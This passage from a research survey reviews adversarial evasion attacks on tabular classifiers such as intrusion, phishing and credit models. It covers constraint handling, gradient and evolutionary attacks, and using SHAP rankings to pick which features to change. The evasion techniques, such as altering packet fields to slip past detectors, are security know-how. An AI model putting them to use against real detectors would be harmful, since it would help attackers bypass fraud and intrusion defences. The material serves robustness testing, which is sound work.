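- A mutability constraint fixes the features that an attacker cannot change, such as a borrower's date of birth.
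- A range constraint sets the lowest and highest value of a feature. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk models, gives the example that transaction amounts must stay positive.
- A type constraint limits a feature to whole numbers or to a set of categories. Neural networks often receive a category as a one-hot code, a group of columns in which exactly one column is 1 and the rest are 0.
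- A relation constraint links several features. In LCLD, a public credit-scoring dataset, an applicant's open accounts cannot outnumber that applicant's total accounts.

Simonetto and colleagues write relations in a small formal language. A relation compares arithmetic expressions using signs such as $=$ and $\le$, and can join several comparisons with "and" or "or". An expression can also refer to a feature's original value, so a tester can require that a packet count never falls below its original value.

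A record can pass every rule on the list and still be impossible. Take a flow of 2 packets and 400 bytes whose smallest packet has 100 bytes, largest 1,000 and mean 200. It satisfies the rules that the mean must equal the total divided by the count and lie between the smallest and largest values. But two packets of 100 and 1,000 bytes have a mean of 550. Another rule would catch this error, but only if the tester thought to add it. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) acknowledges this limit. It corrects altered flow records to fit its rules, but does not claim that editing a packet trace could produce every corrected record.

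Some researchers require a changed input to be more than possible. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 53 studies, distinguishes feasibility from two other properties. An example is plausible if it would look realistic to an expert, and it preserves semantics if its true class stays the same. Changing a loan applicant from employed to unemployed alters one feature and gives a possible record, but a model that now rejects the loan may be right. The review also cites Kireev and colleagues, who object that an attacker with a feasible record and the desired outcome is a threat even if the true label has changed.

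| What the study takes into account | Studies out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Feasibility in any form | 44 |
| Ranges and types | 38 |
| Mutability | 33 |
| Relations between features | 28 |
| All three of these constraint groups | 13 |
| Plausibility | 11 |
| Preserved semantics | 6 |

Only about a quarter of the studies address all three groups. Relations are the least commonly addressed, probably because they are the hardest to enforce. Nineteen studies enforce them explicitly, and in 14 of these the researchers wrote the rules by hand. Thirteen rely on an implicit method, usually a generative model that imitates the data. Imitation does little to prevent violations. In one test that Dyrmishi and colleagues cite, up to 99% of generated records contained them.

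Newer work has the same gap. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tests cybersecurity classifiers with five attacks, none of which enforces validity, and acknowledges that some of the resulting records could not come from a real network flow. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats every feature it retains as changeable and lists mutability, type, range and relations as future work. Success rates from such studies show how a model behaves on inputs near its data, but they may overstate what an attacker could do.

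### Modifiable, derived and fixed features

Some features change only when others do, so Zhang and colleagues separate derived features from modifiable and fixed ones. They compute each derived feature by formula. For example, the packet rate is the packet count times $10^6$ divided by the duration in microseconds.

If an equation defines total debt as mortgage debt plus card debt, then total debt is a derived feature that the attacker cannot set independently. An inequality, such as a rule that a loan may not exceed some share of income, lets the attacker change both features but limits which combinations of values are allowed.

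Studies differ on which features an attacker can control. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) lists 42 of 82 flow features as attacker-controllable. The list includes packets per second, which is derived from other features, and both the standard deviation of packet length and its square, the variance. Changing every listed feature independently would almost always break these equations. Packets per second also counts packets in both directions, but the study never modifies the statistics of the return direction, so an attacker controls that rate only in part.

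*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection* uses another three-way split, into directly controllable, indirectly controllable and uncontrollable features. The indirectly controllable features are statistics that an attacker can influence by repeating some behaviour across many flows, so they do not match the derived features of Zhang and colleagues. Counts of modifiable features are therefore hard to compare across studies.

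### Masks, clipping and recomputation

The simplest tool is a mask, which multiplies each feature's change by 1 if the feature is modifiable and by 0 otherwise. It guarantees only that the unmodifiable features keep their values. Clipping moves an out-of-range value to the nearest limit, which guarantees that the value is within its range and combines well with an $L_\infty$ budget. Rounding restores whole numbers, and setting the largest column of a one-hot code to 1 and the others to 0 restores a valid category.

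Such corrections can undo an attack whose search didn't enforce the rules. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 flows to test attacks that need only the model's outputs against a tree-based intrusion detector with two numerical and two categorical features. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, both from image research, reached the chosen label every time without data-type constraints, but some records had values as high as 247,739 in columns that must be 0 or 1. With rounding and category repair at the end, success fell to 12.2% for Boundary Attack and 48.3% for HopSkipJump. A2PM, an attack designed for tabular data, reached 84.5%.

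Invalid attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. Untargeted HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of predictions without type rules and 42.9% with them. Silva and colleagues then discounted records that lay implausibly far from the original or had broken category codes, which reduced the 81.8% to 0.12%. On their robustness scale from 0 to 100, the detector scored 73 against the strongest unconstrained attack after this discount, but only 13 against the strongest attack suited to tabular data. A tester who used only unconstrained image attacks and discarded the impossible records would have called this detector robust. The study left relations between features to future work, so even the records it counted as valid were checked against only some of the listed conditions.

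Recomputation enforces relations that are equations. The attacker changes the modifiable features and then calculates the derived ones from the new values. The equations then hold exactly, but a later step can break them.

Suppose an attack changes a flow from 10 packets in 1 second to 12 packets in 2 seconds. The recomputed rate falls from 10 to 6 packets per second, and the record is consistent. The perturbation to packets, duration and rate is $(2, 1, -4)$. If the perturbation's $L_2$ norm is twice the budget, the standard projection halves every change.

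| | Packets | Seconds | Recorded rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original flow | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Full change | 12 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Every change halved | 11 | 1.5 | 8 | 7.33 |

No other fraction would have worked either. If the attacker keeps a fraction $s$ of the change, the recorded rate is $10 - 4s$ and the true rate is $(10 + 2s)/(1 + s)$. These are equal only for $s = 0$ and $s = 1$, so every point strictly between the two valid flows is invalid. This happens because the formula involves division. Relations that only add features still hold when the changes are scaled, because halving every change halves the change on both sides of the equation.

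Recomputing the rate after the projection restores consistency but exceeds the budget. The full perturbation has length 4.58 in these raw units, so the budget is half that, 2.29. With the correct rate, the halved change becomes $(1,\ 0.5,\ -2.67)$, which has length 2.89. Scaling the full perturbation by about 0.365 instead fits the budget but gives 10.73 packets. If the tester then rounds the packet count and recomputes the rate, 11 packets stays within the budget and 10 exceeds it.

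Each correction can therefore undo another, so a record needs checking against all the rules and the budget after the last step. Zhang and colleagues recalculate derived features and then project onto an $L_2$ budget, so the rates are consistent only if they are recalculated again after the projection. Applying the budget only to the modifiable features avoids this conflict. However, the derived features then have no limit of their own, which makes the budget looser than one that covers every feature.

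### Penalties and evolutionary search

Constrained projected gradient descent, or CPGD, adds the rules to the function that PGD tries to increase. Each rule gets a penalty, which is zero when the record obeys the rule and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. The attack follows the gradient of

$$L'(x) = \ell(h(x), y) - \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \text{penalty}(x, \omega)$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss and $h$ is the model. Simonetto and colleagues illustrate this with LCLD, where a loan must run for 36 or 60 months in addition to the rule about accounts:

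$$\min(|\text{term} - 36|,\ |\text{term} - 60|) + \max(0,\ \text{open} - \text{total})$$

A 40-month loan for an applicant with 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total has a penalty of $4 + 2 = 6$, because the term is 4 months away from 36 and the open accounts exceed the total by 2. The gradient then pushes the term towards 36 and the two account numbers towards each other.

A penalty does not guarantee that the changed input obeys the rules, because the attack can accept a small violation in exchange for a larger gain in loss. In the example, the penalty also adds a number of months to a number of accounts, so the scaling of the features determines which rule has the most weight. Still, the attack takes the rules into account during the search. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021), which introduced CPGD, found that plain PGD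 produced no valid adversarial examples against either of two models, whatever the number of iterations. Adding a solver to repair PGD's output did not help.

CPGD itself rarely succeeds, and Simonetto and colleagues traced this to how it searches. Their improved version, CAPGD, makes four changes:

- It starts with a large step and halves it when progress stalls, for instance when fewer than 75% of recent steps raised $L'$. CPGD shrinks its step on a fixed schedule.
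- It adds momentum, so each move continues partly in the direction of the previous one.
- It runs from two starting points, the original record and a random point within the budget, in case one leads into a region of invalid records.
- After each step, it repairs equations of the form "feature = expression" by setting the feature to the value of the expression.

The repair preserves ranges, types and fixed features but does not enforce inequalities between features. It can also push the perturbation over the budget, as recomputing the rate did, and the attack then has to bring it back within the budget.

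MOEVA is a genetic algorithm, so it needs no gradients. It keeps a population of candidate records, varies and combines them, and selects the best for the next generation. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) describes its three objectives: a low probability for the correct label, a small perturbation and a low total penalty. Because MOEVA needs only output probabilities, it also works on random forests. Its weakness is that it has to evaluate many candidates.

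The Constrained Adaptive Attack, or CAA, runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD failed. Simonetto and colleagues tested it on four datasets, covering phishing addresses (URL), credit applications (LCLD), hospital patients (WiDS) and botnet traffic (CTU), with five neural network designs for each. They attacked only records from the class an attacker would want to escape, such as rejected loans, with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. They measured robust accuracy, the percentage of records that the model still classifies correctly under attack. An attack that produces an invalid record counts as a failure. The table gives results for six of the 20 combinations.

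| Dataset and model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| LCLD, RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| LCLD, STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| WiDS, TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| CTU, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CTU, STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

CPGD and CAPGD use the same kind of penalty, but CAPGD's improved search lowered accuracy on the first model in the table by a further 81 percentage points. When a gradient attack performs poorly on constrained data, the cause may therefore be a poor search rather than a lack of information in the gradient. CAA left models with the lowest or joint lowest robust accuracy in every combination but one, where a graph-based search beat it by 0.6 points. It was up to five times faster than MOEVA. On the first model,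 CAPGD took 1 second, CAA 17 and MOEVA 75.

The gradient attack, CAPGD, failed completely on the botnet data, which has 360 linear constraints, while the evolutionary search, MOEVA, broke some of the same models. Simonetto and colleagues report that CAPGD becomes less effective as the number of constraints grows or as each constraint involves more features. The RLN model for botnets kept a robust accuracy of 94.0% when MOEVA ran for 100 generations, but its robust accuracy fell to zero with 1,000. TabTransformer and STG remained robust even at 1,000 generations, though a longer or different search might succeed.

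Djilani and colleagues later applied CAA to tabular foundation models, which learn general patterns from synthetic tables and classify new records using labelled examples from the user. On LCLD, robust accuracy was 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL, compared with 52.6% for STG, the most robust specialised model. In these attacks, the attacker had access to the model's weights and the labelled examples.

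### Rules mined from data

CAA requires someone to write the rules, whereas *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts them from training data. It uses a database technique to find denial constraints, which are combinations of comparisons that should never all be true at once. In the phishing data, for example, a page cannot have both 100% empty links and 20% external links. The technique allows some exceptions, so a single malformed record does not eliminate a useful rule.

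The attack then runs TabPGD, a version of PGD for tables that scales each step to the feature's range, rounds integer features to whole numbers and keeps category codes valid. An optional second stage reduces the number of changed features by repeatedly freezing the least useful one, as measured by $g_i \delta_i / R_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss at the altered record, $\delta_i$ is the change and $R_i$ is the feature's range. This measure is close to an attribution score for the attack itself, with the original record as the baseline.

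In the second stage, the logic solver Z3 repairs any record that breaks a mined rule. Each extra change might restore the correct label, so the system lets the solver change as few features as possible, starting with those that appear in the fewest rules. Any solution the solver finds is guaranteed to satisfy the mined rules, but those may differ from the real ones.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested mined rules using a bank marketing dataset and four handwritten rules from earlier work by two of the team, Deutch and Frost. They counted how many real records the mined rules accepted and how many deliberately broken records the rules rejected. For comparison, they also mined rules with an older method, Valiant's algorithm.

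| Mined rules | Number of rules | Real records accepted | Broken records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The chosen set is the best compromise, but it still rejects more than a tenth of real clients and accepts a quarter of the broken records. The test also treats common patterns as requirements. One of the four handwritten rules requires every student to be single and at most 35 years old. This holds for 99.8% of the records, but students can be married. Rules based on data describe what is usual, so they can reject unusual but possible inputs that an attacker could use.

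Denial constraints also cannot express the equation for a packet rate, because they compare values without doing arithmetic. Many such constraints could at best limit the rate to a range around its true value. Derived features therefore still need handwritten formulas, even if a miner supplies the other constraints.

The choice of rules also affects conclusions about robustness. Sheatsley and colleagues, using rules from Valiant's algorithm, concluded that constraints make models considerably harder to attack, with at most 60.0% of attempts both valid and successful on phishing data. Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6% with the same kind of rules. Their attack reached 77.7% even before the solver's repair. A tuned version of ordinary PGD reached 3.3% before the repair and 67.1% after it. Much of the apparent protection came from using attacks poorly suited to tabular data. On the bank data,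 however, rules of this kind missed more than 90% of the broken records, so satisfying them is weak evidence that a real page could exist.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested this on 11 real phishing pages, trying by hand to build a page for each altered record. At best, about 55% of the attempts produced a working page that evaded the detector. Attacks that followed the mined rules did no better than an attack that changed few features, because the miner had missed subtle dependencies between proportions of links. Eleven pages are a small sample, but the result fits the rest of the study. The original record already satisfies the relations between features, so changing fewer features gives fewer chances to break one.

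*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses CaFA for its tests on tabular data because the method keeps inputs valid. Djilani and colleagues ruled out CaFA for their datasets, which had too many constraints for its mining step.

### Limited perturbations and learned repair

*Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees* (Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud, 2025) presents TCGE, an algorithm that takes an existing attack and applies as much of its perturbation as the rules permit. TCGE handles linear and nonlinear relations and works with white-box and black-box attacks. The paper tests it in four domains and reports that it was more effective and faster than an attack designed for constrained tables.

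They describe the result as a guarantee of examples that are both valid and evasive. An algorithm can guarantee validity by staying within the permitted set, but evasion isn't guaranteed for every model and budget, since a model may give the same label to every permitted record within the budget. Shrinking a perturbation is also not enough when features must satisfy an equation, such as the one for packet rate, because the straight line from the original flow to the halved flow had no valid intermediate point.

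Another approach is to learn what real records look like. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noisy data back into realistic data. The method, CARDIFF, alternates several PGD steps with several denoising steps. Each denoising step also moves the record in the direction that most quickly reduces the total violation $\Phi$, the sum of the squared violations of six relations in LCLD.

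| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) | Violation $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6 | 29.9 |
| CPGD | 51.4 | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8 | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8 | 1.84 |

CARDIFF reduced the violation to about an eighth of CPGD's and caused misclassifications more often than CPGD or PGD did. But its violation was still 1.84, and a record that only nearly satisfies an equation is invalid. The table reports accuracy and violation separately, so it does not show how many misclassified records satisfied all six relations. Squaring also lets a few records with large violations dominate $\Phi$, which may help to explain why CAPGD's figure is high even though it produced many valid records from LCLD in the tests by Simonetto and colleagues.

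The diffusion method needs smooth constraints, so it cannot directly handle a rule that a value must be either 36 or 60 months. It also works best when the record starts close to real data. A diffusion model therefore makes a record more realistic but does not guarantee that it meets every constraint. For this reason, *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data Using Generative Models* combines a generative model with a final repair step, arguing that repair can give guarantees that constraint-aware optimisation alone may not.

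### Passing influence through derived features

If derived features are masked out of a ranking, the ranking leaves out the effect of changing them indirectly. Suppose a detector's score for "malicious" is $f = n - 5r$, where $n$ is the packet count and $r = n/T$ is the rate over $T$ seconds. If $T = 2$, adding one packet raises $n$ by 1 and $r$ by 0.5, so the score changes by $1 - 5 \times 0.5 = -1.5$. A tester who masked the rate and looked only at the packet count's slope of +1 would remove packets to lower the score, but each removed packet would raise it by 1.5.

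In general, the slope for a modifiable feature $u_j$ must include every derived feature $d_k$ that depends on it:

$$\frac{dF}{du_j} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial u_j} + \sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial d_k}\,\frac{\partial d_k}{\partial u_j}$$

Here $F$ is the detector as a function of the features an attacker can set, with the derived features computed inside it. For a flow of 10 packets in 2 seconds, the slope for duration is $-5 \times (-10/4) = 12.5$ per second. Duration has the steeper slope of the two modifiable features in these units, but a ranking based on $f$ would put it last because the detector does not use duration directly. Automatic differentiation includes the extra terms if the formula for the rate is part of the computation. An attack that masks the gradient first and recomputes the rate afterwards omits these terms.

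Attribution scores need the same correction. For example, the score $f$ rises from −40 for a baseline flow of 10 packets in 1 second to −18 for an input flow of 12 packets in 2 seconds, a difference of 22. If the explanation treats packets, duration and rate as independent inputs, their Shapley values are 2, 0 and 20.

The explanation can instead treat only packets and duration as inputs and recompute the rate each time. Changing packets first lowers the score by 8, and then changing duration raises it by 30. In the other order, changing duration raises the score by 25, and then changing packets lowers it by 3. Averaging the two orders gives −5.5 for packets and 27.5 for duration, which again add up to 22.

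| | Packets | Duration | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent inputs | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Rate recomputed | −5.5 | 27.5 | none |

Recomputing the rate from packets and duration changes the sign of the packet count's influence, and duration goes from having no influence to having the most. Deleting the rate from the first ranking would have left the packet count at the top. A tester must therefore account for influence through derived features before ranking the inputs. Recomputing the rate also means that the records the explanation method queries are consistent, at least with the rule that rate equals packets divided by duration. It requires a sensible baseline, because a row of zeros would mean dividing zero packets by zero seconds.

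The formulas relating features to each other are not always available. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (*Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, 2026) estimate the dependencies from data with a group of neural networks that predict each feature from the features that determine it. When their attack, LCSA, changes one feature, these networks adjust the features that depend on it, and the gradient flows back through the same connections. LCSA beat existing methods in 45 of 50 tested configurations.

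A learned dependency is only approximate, and LCSA also lets each dependent feature change by some amount of its own. It then discards records that are much less likely than the original under the learned model, but a record with a slightly wrong packet rate could still pass. Zhou and colleagues guide the attack with gradients rather than attribution scores, but their results support carrying changes through to dependent features, whichever method ranks the features.

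## Choosing features by the rank of their scores

The simplest guidance rule ranks the features by their scores, drops those the attacker cannot change, and alters the top $k$. It suits an $L_0$ budget. Researchers used this rule with gradients years before they tried it with attribution scores, so a gradient ranking is the obvious comparison for an attribution ranking.

### Saliency maps rank features by gradient

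Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA. The attacker has white-box access and chooses a target class $t$. Let $F_j(x)$ be the model's output for class $j$. The Jacobian is the table of slopes $\partial F_j/\partial x_i$, with one entry for every pair of class and feature. JSMA uses it to give each feature $i$ the score

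$$S(x,t)[i] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A feature scores highly if raising it increases the target output and decreases the others. The attack raises the top feature by a fixed amount, recomputes the Jacobian at the new input and repeats. It stops when the model outputs the target class or the number of changed features reaches the limit. The attack uses a second map, with the signs reversed, to choose features to lower.

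Suppose a detector outputs probabilities for "benign" and "malicious", and the target is "benign". The two probabilities add up to 1, so their slopes are equal and opposite.

| Feature | Slope of "benign" | Slope of "malicious" | Score for raising | Score for lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.16 | 0 |
| $v$ | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| $w$ | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |

An attacker who can only raise features starts with $u$, and one who can also lower them starts with $v$. Every non-zero score is the square of a slope, so it measures sensitivity rather than influence. On a detector like this, JSMA therefore ranks features by the size of their gradient.

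For images, Papernot and colleagues choose two pixels at a time, because few single pixels have both a positive slope for the target class and a negative slope for the other classes combined. In their example, one pixel has slopes of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the others, and another has −0.5 and −6. Each pixel fails one condition, but their summed slopes, 4.5 and −5.9, meet both. These slopes are possible for raw class scores but not for probabilities, whose slopes must add up to zero across classes. On a two-class detector with probability outputs, the best pair is the top two features, so searching through pairs gains nothing.

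JSMA reached the chosen label in 97.10% of attempts against a neural network that reads handwritten digits. It changed 4.02% of the 784 pixels on average, or about 32.

The search through pairs becomes slow for larger images because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pixels. *FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the full Jacobian with two gradients. The first points towards lowering the output for the current class and, optionally, raising the output for one candidate class. The second points towards raising the outputs for all the alternatives. The attack rescales and adds the two gradients, then changes the pixels with the largest totals. The table shows results for changing 8 of the 1,024 pixels in small colour images, with the average time per image in microseconds.

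| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 time | CIFAR-100 success | CIFAR-100 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 7.55% | 3 | 15.31% | 3 |
| JSMA | 43.79% | 11,769 | 43.87% | 61,166 |
| Weighted JSMA | 51.56% | 8,641 | 49.78% | 51,065 |
| FastJSMA | 43.98% | 339 | 45.30% | 751 |

FastJSMA was about 35 times faster than JSMA on CIFAR-10 and 81 times faster on CIFAR-100, with a similar success rate. It also ran on ImageNet, where both older versions ran out of memory. Weighted JSMA, which takes the class probabilities into account, still fooled the model more often. The speedup matters little for flow records, because 80 features form only 3,160 pairs to search. The comparison with random selection is more useful to a tester, since it shows that ranking features by gradient multiplied the success rate by about six on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100.

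### Attribution rankings for intrusion detectors

Okada, Jmila and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Driven Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detectors*, compute scores for malicious flows that the detector already misses, to find which features make an attack look benign. They use Kernel SHAP, so the attacker needs neither gradients nor a substitute model. They average the scores over the missed flows and shortlist three features. They then plot missed and detected flows along those features and check how strongly each feature correlates with the others. A person then picks one feature, preferably one that can change without affecting many others.

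ETA, short for explainable transfer-based attack, assumes an attacker who cannot query the detector. In *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024) train an ensemble of neural networks and tree models as a substitute for the detector. They adjust the weight of each model during the attack so that the adversarial input fools all of them, not just the easiest. The attack relies on transfer, which means that inputs that fool the substitute often fool the real detector too.

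ETA selects features in two stages. It first ranks them with SAGE, which applies Shapley values to the improvement in the model's predictions over a whole dataset, not to the output for one input. It then attacks the model through each of the highest-ranked features, usually ten, and keeps those whose success rate passes a threshold. The rule therefore requires both influence and sensitivity. The researchers give these figures for six features of botnet traffic:

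| Feature | SAGE importance | Success when changed alone |
|---|---|---|
| PSH flag count | 0.1750 | 66.7% |
| URG flag count | 0.1000 | 35.1% |
| Mean packet length | 0.0250 | 5.0% |
| Flow duration | 0.0250 | 100% |
| Total time between forward packets | 0.0125 | 100% |
| Minimum idle time | 0.0125 | 100% |

A tester who took the two most important features would choose the two flag counts, although changing any one of three less important features succeeded every time. The researchers picked these six features to illustrate the contrast, so the table does not show how common it is. It does show that the most influential feature can be a poor one to change in a trained detector, as in the linear example.

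*When Explanations Help Attackers* (Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues, IFIP Networking 2026) examines a convolutional neural network that reads the first ten packets of a connection. The network takes 60 inputs, six for each packet: length, time since the previous packet, direction, TCP window size, time-to-live (TTL) and TCP flags. The researchers use DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, to score the inputs on 100 malicious flows from the public InSDN dataset. They divide each score by the flow's total and rank the inputs by their median share. The TTL of the fourth packet ranks highest.

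### From a ranked feature to a new value

A ranking doesn't determine what value to give a feature, so each attack needs a further rule. Okada and colleagues choose the direction from their plots, moving detected flows towards the region where missed flows lie. ETA uses attribution scores to help select the features, then estimates a gradient by comparing the substitute's outputs at random nearby points, varying only those features. It moves each one by a fixed step, in a direction set by the sign of the estimated gradient.

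Mangiacapre and colleagues search without gradients at this stage. They move one feature in whole-number steps towards its lowest or highest allowed value until the label changes, then record the smallest change that worked. If no step changes the label, they restore the feature and try the next of the top three.

Vu, Lai and Nguyen (2024), in *XSub*, take the new values from another input. Their attack assumes a service that returns an explanation with each prediction. The attacker picks another class at random, collects several of its images and keeps the one with the highest single SHAP score, which the researchers call the golden sample. The attack then replaces the original's top $k$ features with the golden sample's top $k$, matching them by rank:

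$$x' = x - \alpha\,\delta_{x,k} + \beta\,\delta_{G,k}$$

Here $\delta_{x,k}$ contains the values of the original's top $k$ features and zeros elsewhere, and $\delta_{G,k}$ is defined the same way for the golden sample. Setting $\alpha = \beta = 1$ gives a plain substitution, while larger values exaggerate it.

With one pixel changed per CIFAR-10 image, the attack's success rate rose from 10.30% at $\alpha = 1$ to 79.62% at $\alpha = 100$. But the formula has no clipping step, and a factor of 100 pushes a pixel far outside the range of a real image, so 10.30% is a better guide to how often a valid one-pixel substitution succeeds.

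XSub would need changes to work on flow records. Pixels share a scale, but the top-ranked feature may be a duration in one flow and a packet count in another, so matching by rank could put a packet count in the duration column. A tester could instead copy the same feature from the other record and then recompute the derived features, but the mixed record may still break relations that both originals satisfied.

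### Constraints in earlier guided attacks

Okada and colleagues tested their chosen changes on real traffic in a laboratory network and confirmed that the attacks still worked. This test is stronger evidence of feasibility than a check on an edited record, because a record extracted from real traffic satisfies every relation between features, including any that a tester might forget to list.

ETA enforces its rules on the feature vector by applying a mask, clipping values to the range observed for that type of attack, and computing derived features with formulas. Zhang, Han and colleagues acknowledge that this does not modify the packets. Mangiacapre and colleagues restrict changes to whole numbers within each field's limits and aim for consistency with the protocol, but they too change the model's inputs rather than rebuild the traffic.

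These studies contradict a later claim by the developers of the universal attack PX-UAP, Zhang and colleagues (a different team). Zhang and colleagues write that earlier guided attacks on intrusion detectors "do not consider realistic network domain constraints", citing Okada and colleagues and a 2018 paper by Marino and co-authors. The claim is wrong about Okada and colleagues, whose method includes a test on real traffic. It also overlooks ETA, which the PX-UAP paper cites elsewhere. According to Mangiacapre and colleagues, the method of Marino and co-authors explains why records were misclassified by making small changes that correct the classification. It was not meant to evade detection.

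It would have been fair to say only that Okada and colleagues have no automatic procedure for enforcing constraints, because a person selects the feature and works out how to change it. PX-UAP and ETA can process thousands of records without this manual work.

### How much the ranking contributes

Okada and colleagues tested two types of attack, password guessing and cross-site scripting, against two neural networks. They trained one network on CIC-IDS2017 and the other on TON_IoT, both public datasets, and then adjusted each with traffic from their own laboratory. The evasion rate was 95.65% for password guessing against the CIC-IDS2017 model and 100% in the other three cases. An earlier white-box version, which used integrated gradients, had reached the same rates on the CIC-IDS2017 model. Okada and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with another attack, so their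 results don't show whether a different way of choosing features would have done as well.

Mangiacapre and colleagues compared their ranking with random selection. They applied the ranking from their first 100 flows to 100 new ones, and changing only the top-ranked feature, the fourth packet's TTL, made the detector miss 94% of them. Changing the second- and third-ranked features didn't work on any of the remaining six flows. Random selection, with up to three features tried one at a time, succeeded on 54% of flows. However, the random test used the original 100 flows, so the two figures come from different samples.

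If three random tries succeed 54% of the time, each try succeeds about 23% of the time, assuming that tries are independent and flows are alike. That is equivalent to about 14 of the detector's 60 inputs each being able to change the label alone. Under the same assumptions, a random search would reach 94% after about 11 tries. For this detector, the ranking therefore saved an attacker roughly ten tries per flow, which is useful but a smaller gain than the difference between 54% and 94% suggests.

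Most benign flows in the dataset had a TTL of 128 in the fourth packet, and no malicious flow did. The detector may have learned a quirk of the test network, and other ranking methods might have revealed it just as easily. SHAP was less reliable for other fields. Packet direction ranked third among the six fields, but changing it never altered a prediction in the random test. TCP flags had low scores, yet changing them in the fourth, fifth, seventh or eighth packet succeeded every time.

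Zhang, Han and colleagues compared ETA with five other attacks on eight sets of traffic from CIC-IDS2017 and Kitsune, a dataset of video-camera networks. The other attacks were JSMA, Carlini and Wagner's attack, HopSkipJump, a generative network and ZOO, which estimates gradients from outputs. ETA's average success rate was over 70%, while the generative network, the best of the others, averaged about 46%. The table shows some results for Mirai botnet traffic from Kitsune.

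| Detector | JSMA | Carlini and Wagner | ETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic neural network | 89.97% | 98.72% | 84.62% |
| DeepNet, a neural network | 83.35% | 88.34% | 85.56% |
| Random forest | 0.00% | 12.10% | 62.76% |
| XGBoost, a tree ensemble | 7.35% | 18.12% | 59.40% |
| KitNET, an anomaly detector | 1.21% | 2.56% | 69.66% |

ETA did not beat Carlini and Wagner's attack on either neural network, and its advantage over JSMA appears mainly on the other detectors. Both of those attacks used a neural network as their substitute, while ETA used an ensemble that included trees. The table therefore doesn't show how much of ETA's advantage comes from choosing features and how much from using a better substitute.

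An ablation test, which removes one part of a method at a time, comes closer to showing whether the choice of features matters. When the substitute was an ensemble, feature selection improved transfer by an average of 30%. However, the test compared the selected features with all features, not with a random selection of the same size, so concentrating the attack on fewer features may have helped regardless of which ones they were.

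In one experiment, ETA's success stayed between 89.5% and 90.02% as the sensitivity threshold for selecting features varied from 0.01 to 0.66. The lowest threshold admits almost any feature with a measurable effect, so a strict sensitivity test seems to have added little.

| Attack | Scores | Compared with random features? | Compared with a gradient ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastJSMA | Gradients | Yes | Yes, JSMA |
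| Okada and colleagues | Kernel SHAP | No | No |
| ETA | SAGE and a sensitivity test | No | JSMA, but with a different substitute |
| XSub | SHAP | No | No |
| Mangiacapre and colleagues | DeepSHAP | Yes | No |

Vu and colleagues compare XSub only with EG-Booster's published black-box success rate of 28.87%. No study in the table compares attribution and gradient rankings of the same features using the same attack on the same model. Mangiacapre and colleagues could easily have run this test because they had access to the model's internals. The evidence supports ranking features over guessing, but it doesn't show whether ranking by attribution works better than ranking by gradient.

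### How many features to change

In principle, an attack that searches for the best values cannot become less successful as the number of features $k$ grows, because it can leave the extra features unchanged, but the gains may shrink. FastJSMA's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 26.0% with 2 pixels to 69.5% with 50, with slower gains after about 36.

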